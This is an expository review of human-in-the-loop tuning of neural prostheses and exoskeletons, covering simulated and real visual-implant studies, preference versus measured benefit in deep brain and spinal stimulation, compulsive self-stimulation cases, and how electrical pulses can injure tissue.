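### Tests on simulated patients

Granley and colleagues ran the tuning on 100 simulated patients, each with parameters drawn at random from these ranges. In each comparison, the patient chose the first option with probability

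1 / (1 + exp(−(d2 − d1) / σ))

where d1 and d2 are the errors of the two predicted percepts and σ determines how unreliable the answers are. With σ at 0.01, the value in the main experiment, the patient picked the better option 73 per cent of the time when the errors differed by 0.01, and 95 per cent of the time when they differed by 0.03.

The researchers compared the tuned encoder with the same network using guessed parameters. They guessed in two ways, by taking the middle of each range and by drawing values at random. They expected the result for an untuned real patient to fall between the results of these two methods.

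| Encoder | Error | Digits recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed parameters | 0.25 to 1.1 | 58.6 to 78.3% |
| Tuned by comparisons | 0.071 | 92% |
| True parameters | 0.05 | 95.5% |

Even measured from the better guess, tuning closed about 90% of the gap in error and 80% of the gap in digit recognition. It improved the percepts of 99 of the 100 patients. The first few answers helped little, but the percepts were good after 20 comparisons, and after about 75 they were close to those produced with the true parameters. The researchers estimate ten seconds per comparison, so 75 would take less than 13 minutes. That excludes the time needed to measure each electrode's threshold, which the encoder assumes is known.

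In this experiment, the error measure d was the training objective, determined the simulated patients' choices, and was the main measure of success. The patients therefore chose by the same criterion that the network had been trained to optimize. The digit reader is a more independent check, but it is also a network, and its inputs are predicted percepts.

Granley and colleagues also tested the method under worse conditions with 25 simulated patients, first by making the patients' answers less reliable. They called a comparison essentially random if the patient had a 35 to 65 per cent chance of choosing each option. When 26, 38 or 48 per cent of comparisons were essentially random, tuning worked about as well as with perfectly reliable answers. When two thirds were, it did no better than guessing the parameters, or only slightly better.

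This tolerance partly depends on which mistakes the simulated patients made. They erred mainly when the two percepts were almost equally good, so a wrong choice did little harm. A tired, inattentive user will sometimes choose the worse option even when the difference is obvious, and those errors mislead the search more.

Next, the researchers introduced errors into the forward model. Changing the paths of the nerve fibres had little effect, because the encoder already coped well with such changes. They then set each electrode's true threshold to between a quarter and four times the assumed value. Tuning produced slightly worse percepts than before, but it still did better than both the guesses and the encoder with the patient's true parameters. With the wrong thresholds, the true parameters were no longer the best, and the search found other values that partly made up for the error. A clinician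 therefore should not treat the tuned values as measurements of the eye, because a tuned implant position of 0.3 millimetres off centre may be compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

In the last test, the patients' true parameters lay up to 50 per cent outside the ranges used in training. Tuning again beat both alternatives, but the percepts were worse than for patients within the ranges. All of these wrong models were versions of the same model, in which every phosphene is an oval and the ovals are added together. The tests do not show what happens if a real patient's vision does not fit that model.

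### Sighted people in place of simulated patients

Fauvel and Chalk had already tuned simulated prosthetic vision using the choices of sighted people, though with a simpler, linear approximation of the forward model. Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, tested the full method of Granley and colleagues with 17 sighted students aged 18 to 21. Each student was assigned a random set of patient parameters, and a monitor showed what the forward model predicted a person with those parameters would see.

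In each comparison, participants saw two percepts side by side and chose the one that looked more like the target. They knew the target only from a description, such as "number eight". A monitor cannot reproduce the glare of a very bright phosphene, so a number next to each percept gave its brightness. The researchers had told participants that 1 was too dim, 2 was ideal, and higher values were increasingly excessive.

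Participants made 60 comparisons to tune the encoder in each of three conditions: the standard set-up, wrong thresholds, and patient parameters outside the training range. In 39 further comparisons, they judged the tuned encoder against the same network with every patient parameter set to the middle of its range, and against the naive encoder.

Sixteen of the 17 participants preferred the tuned encoder in the standard condition, all 17 did with wrong thresholds, and 14 did outside the training range. The average odds of choosing it over the naive encoder correspond to a rate of more than 99 per cent in the standard condition, 99 per cent with wrong thresholds and 88 per cent outside the training range. Each participant made too few test comparisons for the first two percentages to be precise, so they mean little more than "almost always". The preference was strongest among participants whose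 simulated phosphenes were large and elongated, and weaker among those whose percepts had little distortion to begin with.

The error fell only to 0.27 during tuning in the standard condition, compared with 0.071 for the simulated patients. Granley and colleagues got about the same error, 0.25, without any tuning from the better of their two guesses. The comparison is approximate because Schoinas and colleagues describe their figure as mean squared error, while the earlier figures include the VGG19 term.

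The researchers also compared participants' choices with those a simulated patient would have made. The choices matched only about half the time in all three conditions, as would be expected by chance.

This undermines the simulated results as a forecast for people. Even in the noisiest simulation, where tuning hardly helped, the simulated patients must have chosen the percept with the lower error at least 55 per cent of the time. This follows from the definition of a random comparison: the chance of picking the better option was at least 50 per cent in two thirds of the comparisons and at least 65 per cent in the rest. The real participants' rate was at or below the lowest that the simulations covered, and their final error was about what the simulations would predict for such answers. The figure of 0.071 after tuning and the estimate that 75 comparisons are enough apply to users who judge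 by the error measure, which these participants mostly did not do.

The agreement figure may overstate the difference somewhat. Many of the pairs the search chose to show may have been close. If the researchers used the simulated patient's random answers instead of its more likely ones, even an identical user would often have disagreed with it. Error also fell during tuning, which suggests that participants' choices were at least partly related to the error measure.

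Still, participants clearly preferred the result. They may have judged consistently, but by different standards from the error measure. Schoinas and colleagues suggest that people took account of perceptual or cognitive factors that the measure leaves out, which is plausible given the design of the task. The measure compared each percept with one particular handwritten eight, while participants compared it with their own idea of an eight. Participants might also prefer an eight that is complete but too bright to one with a piece missing, even when the error measure favors the missing piece. If a pixel should have a brightness of 2, for example, showing it at 5 adds 9 to the squared error, while leaving it dark adds only 4. If people applied such standards consistently, the search could learn them, and participants would like the result even though its error was high.

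The tuned encoder may also have been compared with weak alternatives. The naive encoder often produced shapes that participants could not recognise, and almost any output of the trained network would look better. This cannot explain why participants also preferred the tuned encoder to the same network with average parameters. But in the condition with wrong thresholds, this untuned network sometimes produced far too much brightness, and participants could reject those percepts by reading the number on the screen. Much of the benefit of tuning might come from correcting brightness, which would take fewer than 13 parameters.

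Two further tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could fit the preference function to some of each participant's answers and check whether it predicts the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did with spinal cord stimulation. They could also have participants compare their own tuned encoder with one that someone else tuned for the same simulated eye. If participants had no preference, the tuning would have captured what most viewers want from that eye rather than individual preferences.

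Blind users would face a harder task than these students. The percepts stayed still on a screen and did not fade, whereas phosphenes fade for many implant users. The students also saw both options at once, which implant users usually cannot do.

### Tests in people with visual implants

*Human-in-the-loop optimization of neural encoding strategies for visual neuroprostheses* (Beyeler, Granley and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test so far, in a blind volunteer with a Utah array, a small grid of needle-like electrodes, in the visual cortex. The volunteer said which of two successive stimuli was brighter, and preferential Bayesian optimisation used the answers to adjust pulse timing. The researchers kept the delivered current constant. According to the meeting abstract, the optimised patterns made phosphenes easier to detect on several electrodes and in several sessions, and needed less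 charge to reach the threshold than the standard patterns did.

The abstract describes a single volunteer and gives no figures for the improvement. The encoder it describes was trained to invert a forward model, as in the retinal simulations, but the comparisons were about brightness rather than resemblance to a target image. The result therefore supports the second stage of the method on a simpler problem. Holding the current constant probably mattered, because the search could then make phosphenes brighter only by finding more effective timing.

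*Bayesian optimization of cortical neuroprosthetic vision using perceptual feedback* (Küçükoğlu, Soo and colleagues, 2025) used a participant's ratings to adjust the stimulation current, without an encoder or a target image. The participant was a 27-year-old man, blind after a head injury, with a 96-channel Utah array in his visual cortex. After each stimulus, he rated how well he saw the phosphenes, from 0 (nothing) to 7 (very good). The algorithm adjusted the current on 40 electrodes, each between 0 and 50 microamperes, with a total limit of 500 microamperes.

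Bayesian optimisation usually cannot handle forty settings, so Küçükoğlu and colleagues confined the search to a region around the best stimulus found so far. The region doubled in size after three improvements in a row and halved after 40 failures in a row, and the search ended when the region became very small. This method can miss a better solution elsewhere, and the researchers claim only to have found a good local one. An eight-point rating can carry up to three times as much information as a choice between two options.

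The search took 230 trials and 20 minutes. The man's ratings averaged about 2.6 points higher than in another 230 trials with random stimuli. The algorithm soon settled on a current close to the limit of 500 microamperes, spread over about 30 electrodes. Current alone does not explain the higher ratings, because some random stimuli that also reached the limit scored only 2. The algorithm had learned to favour electrodes that produced phosphenes easily.

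The random trials came straight after the optimised ones, when the man may have been tired and his visual cortex less responsive, so the measured difference between the two may be too large. His ratings also dipped repeatedly towards the end of the optimised session. The researchers suggest using comparisons instead of ratings in future work.

### Brain activity as the training signal

Some implants can record the brain's response as well as stimulate it, so an encoder can learn from that response instead of the user's judgement. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, which Pehuén Moure, Jacob Granley, Fabrizio Grani and their colleagues published in *Neuron* in August 2026, tested this in one blind participant. He too was 27 and blind after a brain injury, and had a 96-channel array implanted in Elche, Spain, for six months. He was probably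 also the participant in Küçükoğlu and colleagues' study, so the two studies may provide evidence from only one person.

The team trained a forward model to predict neural activity instead of a percept. Herrick (2026) explains in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* that the model received the stimulation settings and the brain's resting activity just before each test. The same stimulus can produce different responses at different moments, and the resting activity helps the model account for this.

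The researchers then tried two ways of using the model in reverse to find a stimulus that would produce a chosen pattern of activity. In the first, a second network learned to produce the stimulus in one step, which is fast enough for real-time use. The other started with a candidate stimulus and repeatedly improved it using the forward model's predictions, which takes longer but is more precise. Both came closer to the target activity than conventional methods, used less current, and gave the participant more consistent percepts.

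The study trained its model on recorded brain activity, not on the participant's preferences. His reports showed what that activity meant for his vision. He said whether he saw a phosphene and, in some experiments, described its shape, size, brightness and colour. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* reports that the recorded activity predicted these descriptions better than the stimulus did. This makes sense because the recording comes later in the chain from stimulus to percept. Two identical stimuli may look different to the user if the brain was in a different state each time, and only the recording can reflect that difference.

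Recordings have a practical advantage over comparisons as a training signal because each stimulus can produce measurements on dozens of channels, and the user does not have to decide anything. The forward model can therefore learn from data about the user's own brain, whereas Granley and colleagues' model took its form and parameter ranges from other people's drawings and ratings.

Recordings of neural activity may also shorten the fitting of an implant. Grani and colleagues earlier studied two other participants in the same research programme and found that activity near the stimulated electrode was higher when the participants reported seeing a phosphene. The activity also rose and fell with perceived brightness, according to comments published by Science Media Centre Spain. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh says clinicians might be able to find thresholds faster by using recordings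 instead of relying on patients' answers alone. For an array with thousands of electrodes, even a rough estimate from recordings could save the user many hours of answering "yes" or "no".

The method needs electrodes that record from the visual cortex, which an implant in the eye does not have. Electrodes on the scalp are one possible substitute. *Decoding electroencephalographic responses to visual stimuli compatible with electrical stimulation* describes earlier simulations in which the cortex's response guided stimulation of the optic nerve, and a similar approach in mice, with stimulation and recording in the same part of the cortex. Scalp recordings are much coarser than those from a Utah array, so they might show that a user saw something without showing what shape it was.

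Someone also has to decide which brain activity to aim for. The *Neuron* study found that stimulation could produce only a small set of activity patterns, all related to the brain's own. The recordings do not show which of these looks most like a door to a particular user, or which is uncomfortably bright. Recordings could supply most of the data for the forward model and leave the user only to choose between the percepts that stimulation can produce. Those choices would still need to be reliable, and the students' choices suggest that an error formula is a poor substitute for the user's judgment.

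## When the preferred setting is not the most beneficial one

The students who tuned a simulated retinal implant often disagreed with an error formula, but this harmed no one. Disagreement matters more when the formula measures a patient's stiffness, pain or effort in walking. Users can feel all of these, but a quick judgement may miss a change in them or give more weight to something else.

### Less stiffness or fewer side effects

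Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, compared preferences with measured rigidity in two people, a 53-year-old man and a 39-year-old woman. Each held a handle that a motor turned back and forth, and the forearm's resistance was used to score rigidity. The researchers varied only the stimulation frequency and left amplitude, pulse duration and contacts at the values the clinicians had chosen.

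On the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 Hz in steps of 5, stopping early if the participant could not tolerate more. This took about four hours. On the second visit, months later, they tested four frequencies fixed in advance and eight that Bayesian optimisation selected to minimise rigidity. After each change, they waited four minutes and measured rigidity, then asked the participant to weigh symptom relief against side effects and say whether they preferred the new setting or the previous one. Each person made 11 comparisons, from which the researchers estimated a preference function with the probit model.

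Rigidity was lowest at 155 Hz in the man, the highest frequency he could tolerate, and at 185 Hz in the woman, the highest frequency tested. But he most preferred 70 Hz, and she most preferred 89 Hz. Both liked the range between about 70 and 110 Hz, where the reduction in rigidity first reached around 80 per cent of its maximum. An algorithm that minimised only rigidity would have raised the man's stimulation to the limit of his tolerance to gain about the last fifth of that reduction.

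Louie and colleagues suggest that the rigidity score missed side effects that patients notice more easily than examiners do, such as changes in mood or the loss of verbal fluency that high frequencies can cause. This is plausible, but they asked only for an overall preference, not the reasons for it. Eleven answers give only a rough preference curve, and the algorithm had picked the frequencies to estimate rigidity, not preference. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks from the peaks. In the woman's second session, the estimated rigidity at frequencies down to about 85 Hz was within one standard deviation of the minimum, so choosing 89 Hz may have made very little difference to her rigidity.

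Patients also care about how much effort a device takes to live with. In *Pulse Dosing of 10-kHz Paresthesia-Independent Spinal Cord Stimulation Provides the Same Efficacy*, Provenzano, Tate and colleagues (2021) studied 31 people whose spinal cord stimulators relieved back pain with 10,000 pulses per second. Continuous stimulation required about 44 minutes of recharging a day. The researchers had everyone try 20 seconds of stimulation followed by a two-minute pause. Those who preferred this or had no preference then tried ten-minute pauses, and the others tried 20-second pauses. Participants used each schedule for 10 to 14 days.

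Twenty-five of the 31 participants preferred an intermittent schedule. The most popular had ten-minute pauses and needed about eight minutes of recharging a day. Pain scores did not differ significantly between schedules. In a model of how participants chose between the first intermittent schedule and continuous stimulation, pain relief had a weight of 0.399 and recharging 0.184, so relief counted about twice as much. This ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the recharging weight is nearly half the weight. Participants could also tell the schedules apart by how often they had to recharge, and at least one author worked for the manufacturer. Still, a tuning procedure based on pain scores alone would have rated the schedules about equally and missed a saving of half an hour of recharging a day.

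### Comfortable walking and efficient walking

Exoskeleton researchers usually judge a setting by how much energy the wearer uses, calculated from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the wearer's breath. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, tested whether wearers prefer the settings that save the most energy. Ten healthy adults walked with a hip exoskeleton that helped either to bring the thigh forward (flexion) or to push it back (extension), each at four moments in the step. They walked for ten minutes in each condition and indicated with a head movement whether they preferred it to the previous one.

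Participants' preferences had no significant relationship with energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy. At the best average timings, the savings were 6.1 per cent for flexion and 8.4 per cent for extension, compared with wearing the exoskeleton unpowered. Participants did tend to prefer powered to unpowered walking, and powered walking usually took less energy.

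People may be unable to feel such small savings. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, changed the assistance from an ankle exoskeleton every two minutes and asked ten wearers whether their exertion had gone up. On average, energy use had to change by 22.7 per cent before they answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, though people varied widely. The best exoskeletons saved about 14 per cent compared with walking without one. According to the study's model, a wearer with the average threshold would judge a 14 per cent difference correctly about 66 per cent of the time. For the small difference between Young and colleagues' best flexion and extension timings, the figure would be about 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The two studies used different joints and walking times, so these figures are only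 a guide, but they suggest that Young and colleagues' participants chose flexion for some reason other than its energy savings.

Users can nevertheless arrive at efficient settings without aiming for them. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy adults a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked. The participants took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. With that setting, they used 16.6 per cent less energy than with the motors exerting no torque, and an estimated 13.1 per cent less than without the exoskeleton. Liu and colleagues had also found energy savings after tuning a hip exoskeleton by preference alone.

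Schäfer and colleagues then moved each timing up to 8 per cent of a stride earlier or later, and the energy savings did not change significantly. If energy use varies so little around the preferred setting, users lose little by choosing for comfort. However, the researchers moved only one timing at a time, and breath measurements are noisy enough to hide small effects. They also did not tune the exoskeleton to minimise energy use in the same people, so it is unclear how much more energy those people could have saved. On average, the preferred timings were within 12 per cent of a stride of those that earlier studies found by minimising energy use.

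Participants in that study could not change the strength of the push, and comfort and efficiency may conflict more over that setting. *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction* reports that runners with ankle exoskeletons used less energy as the torque increased, up to a limit the runners preferred, though the gains shrank near that limit. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) studied three people walking with a hip exoskeleton. One was most comfortable with the device off but most efficient with the flexion torque close to its maximum, so a search that used only this person's comfort ratings would switch the exoskeleton off.

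### Stimulation that is itself rewarding

Exoskeleton users tend to refuse further increases in torque once it becomes uncomfortable. But some kinds of brain stimulation feel better as the amplitude rises, so users may want more even while the stimulation harms the rest of their lives.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75 per cent of maximum amplitude with short bursts at the maximum. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a higher amplitude. She continued despite episodes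 of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the case report.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded from one case that deep brain stimulation has the potential to be addictive. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but the patient's behaviour resembles that of laboratory rats. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with continuous access to rewarding stimulation of a pathway called the medial forebrain bundle may press a lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion.

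In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the science writer Lone Frank describes a milder case and includes the patient's ratings. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

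| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which also spared the battery. The next day the man asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused.

A learning algorithm given these ratings would choose 4 volts, even if its objective included anxiety, because anxiety was also lowest at 4 volts. Comparisons would lead to the same setting, since the man would presumably pick 4 volts over 3 whenever he tried both. The model would be correct about what he preferred during the test. But neither rating measures whether he would sleep, work or manage his money as well over the following weeks in a state he compared to being high on drugs.

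The algorithm would stop at 4 volts only if his responses stayed the same. Suppose he gets used to the stimulation, and after some weeks 5 volts feels as 4 did before. He now prefers 5 volts, so the algorithm raises the setting. If he keeps getting used to each increase, the algorithm will keep raising the setting until the device reaches its maximum. Giving old answers less weight helps a model keep up with changing preferences, but here it would make the setting rise faster.

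Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different part of the brain, warned Frank that patients with electrodes in the reward system will eventually demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle in depressed patients, said he had never seen hypomania (abnormally high mood and energy) in them. He said the worst reaction to excessive current was a tingling like that from too much coffee. The danger therefore probably depends on the exact target and the patient.

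### Who decides how happy is happy enough

In a paper about the German patient, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks them to. They pointed out that patients do not set their own pacemakers either. They thought that using electricity to make someone happier was not necessarily unethical, but they knew of no evidence that it benefits the person, and the treatment is expensive. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood.

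Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy at one setting of her device, although her compulsions had not diminished. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave it there. Denys switched the device off, saying that his job was to treat her complaints and not to make her happy.

Schermer does not think the goals of medicine settle the matter. If health means normal functioning, making a patient happier without relieving her symptoms is not treatment. If it means being able to achieve one's vital goals, as the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt proposed, the stimulation may have improved this woman's health, provided happiness is one of her goals. Schermer still finds reasons for limits. Surgeons' time is scarce, and feeling good is not the same as doing well. It is unlikely, though possible,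 that the woman's well-being had really improved.

Schermer also asks how far a request made under the influence of the stimulation is the patient's own. This is also a problem for preference learning, because the standard model assumes that the setting does not alter the person judging it. A patient made euphoric by one setting may approve of it for reasons that would not persuade them when calmer. Clinicians could return the patient to a neutral setting before asking which option to keep, but that would not have resolved the German case, because the man made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was close to normal.

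The 1986 patient shows why one kind of feedback is not enough. Her use of the dial indicated that she wanted more stimulation, but she also pleaded for someone to limit her access to it. An algorithm that recorded only her dial use would have learned only that she wanted more.

### When the measured target fails

Replacing the user's judgement with a measurement is not safe either. Louie and colleagues' rigidity score did not measure speech or mood, and energy use does not show whether an exoskeleton makes its wearer feel unsteady. Users know best what is comfortable and what they need to do during the day, and they may notice when an automatic system goes wrong.

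In Tomorrow Edition's *The Problem with Adaptive DBS* (2026), a patient writing as Benjamin describes living with a deep brain stimulator that adjusts its amplitude to beta activity, an electrical brain rhythm that doctors use as a sign of Parkinson's symptoms. When the device failed to detect a strong enough beta signal, he writes, it often dropped to the lowest amplitude in its permitted range, which was right for sleep but too low for the day. Over several weeks he became slower, slurred his speech more, often froze while walking, and fell a few times. This is one person's report, without device recordings or a clinician's assessment.

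On this account, the device treated a missing signal as a sign that he needed little stimulation. Benjamin writes that voluntary movement and medication can also suppress beta activity, and that the signal can disappear even as symptoms worsen. He could tell he was getting worse, but the adaptive mode did not let him make even small adjustments himself, so he needed the clinic for every change. He eventually went back to continuous stimulation, which he could control.

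Other causes might explain some of the decline, and the account does not show how common the problem is. In a note below the account, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano says that adaptive stimulators can detect more than beta activity and that clinicians are still learning how to use them. Benjamin recommends adding data from wearable sensors, which can record tremor, gait and balance during the day. These would track more of the disease's symptoms, but a sensor can lose its signal, and dropping to the lowest amplitude when that happens is a poor default for someone who is walking.

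### Asking again later

Longer trials let users judge effects that they would miss in a short test. Janwani and colleagues asked for a comfort rating every minute during three-minute exoskeleton trials because people in pilot tests had often changed their minds before the end. Learning to walk with an exoskeleton takes much longer. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which participants needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before further training brought no significant energy savings. Users who state a preference in the first session may therefore still be learning to use the device.

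Early judgements can mislead when the body adapts to stimulation. *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor?* studies patients whose stimulators lose some of their effect after initial success. It also examines rebound tremor, a temporary worsening when stimulation stops, by testing patients immediately after switching off and again 72 hours later. A patient who compares "on" with "off" during the rebound will overestimate the benefit of stimulation. An early preference will also overstate the long-term benefit if the effect later fades.

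Provenzano and colleagues' study partly tested delayed ratings. Participants used each schedule for 10 to 14 days before choosing one, and they could switch at any time during the three-month follow-up. Of the 25 who chose an intermittent schedule, four returned to continuous stimulation. Preferences formed over two weeks were therefore fairly durable, but wrong for about one user in six. The study did not record what the same people would have chosen after a few minutes, so it cannot show how much the longer trial improved their decisions.

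The delay makes learning very slow. At 10 to 14 days each, 20 comparisons would take seven to nine months, and the 220 that each participant answered in Zhao and colleagues' spinal cord study would take six to eight years. A more practical design would use quick comparisons to narrow the options to two or three, then long trials to choose between them. This works only if the quick comparisons don't eliminate the best long-term setting, which they might in dystonia, where relief can take weeks.

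Waiting longer before asking for a rating also does little to correct for rewarding stimulation if the question stays the same. The 1986 patient used her stimulator compulsively for at least two years, and might have rated it highly whenever it was on. It would have been better to ask about her past week, for example whether she had eaten regularly and spent time with her family, which her relatives could also have answered.

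### Combining comfort with measured benefit

Designers can also make the algorithm pursue several goals at once, most simply by adding them into a single score. *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025) does this for a back-support device, combining the reduction in muscle activity, perceived discomfort and user preference. Someone then has to decide how much each part counts. For spinal stimulators, Provenzano and colleagues' two-to-one ratio is an average over 31 people, so it may not suit a particular patient. Someone who travels for work may care far more about recharging than someone who stays at home.

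Janwani and colleagues avoided fixed weights. Their algorithm models energy use and comfort separately and looks for the Pareto set, the settings at which neither measure can be improved without worsening the other. For the participant who was most comfortable with the device off, the set ran from no assistance to nearly full flexion torque. It excluded settings such as a late push, which was uncomfortable and inefficient for all three participants. The user can then choose a setting from the set and switch to another when tired or in a hurry.

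The search used 24 three-minute trials, and the whole session lasted three to four hours. To check the result, the researchers had each participant walk with three settings from the Pareto set and three that the model expected to be bad on both measures. The Pareto settings did better as a group in every participant, but this was an easy test to pass. The model also correctly predicted 17 of 18 rankings (nine for comfort and nine for energy use) between pairs of settings within the Pareto set, which is more impressive.

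With Louie and colleagues' data, a clinician could use a simpler rule that requires at least 80 per cent of the achievable reduction in rigidity and lets the patient choose among the frequencies that meet this threshold. Both participants would probably have ended up near the settings they preferred. The rule would matter more for someone who preferred a frequency with almost no effect on rigidity. It would have ruled out the setting that left the compulsions of Denys's patient unchanged, but this was the only setting at which she felt well, so the rule might not have protected her.

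Results from combined objectives also depend on when researchers measure them. In Janwani and colleagues' study, the two participants who were new to the exoskeleton were most comfortable with little torque, while the one with experience found high torque both comfortable and efficient. Practice may explain the difference, although three people are too few to tell. If it does, the Pareto set from a newcomer's first session would be out of date within weeks, and detecting the change would require another session.

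## Electrical harm that the user may not feel

Asking users again after two weeks can reveal a benefit that fades or a chore that wears them down, but not damage that causes no symptoms. The brain and the retina have no pain receptors, so surgeons can operate on the brain of an awake patient, and a detaching retina does not hurt. A pulse can therefore injure the cells beside an electrode while the user sees an ordinary phosphene or nothing at all.

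### How a pulse can injure tissue

Electrons carry the current in a metal electrode, while ions (charged atoms and molecules) carry it in tissue. When a pulse begins, charge collects on both sides of the boundary between metal and tissue, as in a capacitor. Vatsyayan and Dayeh (2022), in *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation*, put this boundary layer at 0.1 to 1 nanometre thick. If the charge only collects there, without causing a reaction, the second phase of the pulse removes it and leaves no chemical change. Platinum can safely pass somewhat more charge than this, because some reactions at its surface are reversible. Günter, Delbeke and Ortiz-Catalan (2019) explain in *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* that the products of these reactions stay attached to the platinum, so the second phase can reverse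 them.

The voltage across the layer keeps rising during the first phase. Above a certain voltage, which depends on the electrode material, reactions begin that the second phase cannot reverse because their products drift away. According to *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces*, the first of these reactions is usually the splitting of water. It releases gas and makes the fluid around the electrode more acidic or more alkaline. A longer pulse at the same current raises the voltage further, so the highest safe current falls as pulse duration increases.

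If the second phase of a pulse returns less charge than the first delivered, some charge stays on the electrode. Over repeated pulses, the electrode's resting voltage shifts, and a pulse that was harmless at the start of a session may later start to split water. One precaution is to short-circuit the electrodes after each pulse to drain any leftover charge. Wilks, Hara and colleagues (2017) did this for 62.5 microseconds after each pulse in bench tests reported in *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*. The Barostim neo treats high blood pressure and heart failure by stimulating pressure sensors in an artery in the neck. Even a perfectly balanced pulse will split water if its first phase is too large.

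Irreversible reactions can also corrode the electrode. Wilks and colleagues write that platinum dissolves in the body at charge densities above 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre, yet regulators have approved spinal cord stimulators for densities up to 150. Researchers examining people with cochlear implants after death have found platinum particles near the electrodes and an immune reaction to them. No one has directly linked these particles to significant harm in a patient, although some evidence suggests that a strong tissue reaction makes an implant less useful.

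Current can also injure neurons by making them fire too much. Active neurons release chemicals that excite their neighbours, and prolonged excitation can let enough calcium into a cell to kill it. In *Comparison of Neural Damage Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, McCreery, Agnew and colleagues tried to separate this effect from damage caused by chemical reactions at the electrode. They placed platinum electrodes and capacitor electrodes, which pass charge without chemical reactions, on the brains of cats and ran both for seven hours with identical pulses. The two types caused similar damage, so these reactions cannot be the whole explanation. However, Günter and colleagues note that the pulses were ideal for platinum, which may have kept its chemical reactions to a minimum. The experiment therefore does not rule out chemical injury from less suitable pulses.

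Overstimulated neurons may become harder to excite before they die, and researchers do not yet know at which settings reduced excitability gives way to cell death. In *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds*, Cone, Ni and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to report stimulation of the visual cortex and found that repeated stimulation raised the smallest current they could detect. A person would see fainter phosphenes, but could not tell whether the cells were only harder to excite or were dying.

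Finally, current heats whatever resists it, and doubling the current quadruples the heat. A single small electrode usually produces very little heat. At the Argus II's cap of 677 microamperes, a resistance of 10 kilohms would produce 4.6 milliwatts while the current flows. Current flows for less than 2 per cent of a typical laboratory test, so the average is below 0.1 milliwatts. Many electrodes running at high pulse rates produce more, and the implant's circuits also add heat.

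### What users notice and what only a recording shows

Pain and excessive brightness are good reasons to reduce the current, but they are not injuries, and the charge at which they appear varies widely between electrodes. In *Somatosensation Evoked by Cortical Surface Stimulation of the Human Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, Kirin, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2019) stimulated the brain area that handles touch in two people who had electrodes on the brain's surface in preparation for epilepsy surgery. They used one pair of electrodes at a time. The participants felt sensations in the thumb, hand or tongue, and marked their strength on a 100-millimetre line from "no sensation" to "strongest sensation".

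For 10 of the 11 pairs analysed, the marks rose almost linearly with the current. Users can therefore tell quite well whether the current through a particular pair has increased, but not how close it is to a safety limit. One participant placed a mark 9 millimetres beyond the end of the line when 3.5 milliamperes passed through one pair, although the researchers' charge limit corresponded to 10 milliamperes. Three of the same participant's eight pairs produced no sensation at any current tested.

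Seizures can begin without any sensation. Stimulation sometimes sets off a burst of synchronised brain activity, called an after-discharge, that continues after the pulses stop. It may die out unnoticed or spread into a seizure. Kirin and colleagues therefore monitored recordings from the electrodes they were not stimulating. If they saw an after-discharge, they waited until a few minutes after it ended before stimulating again. They exceeded 3 milliamperes only if no after-discharge had appeared and the participant's doctors agreed. A seizure in the visual cortex can also produce flashes of light, which an implant user might mistake for phosphenes.

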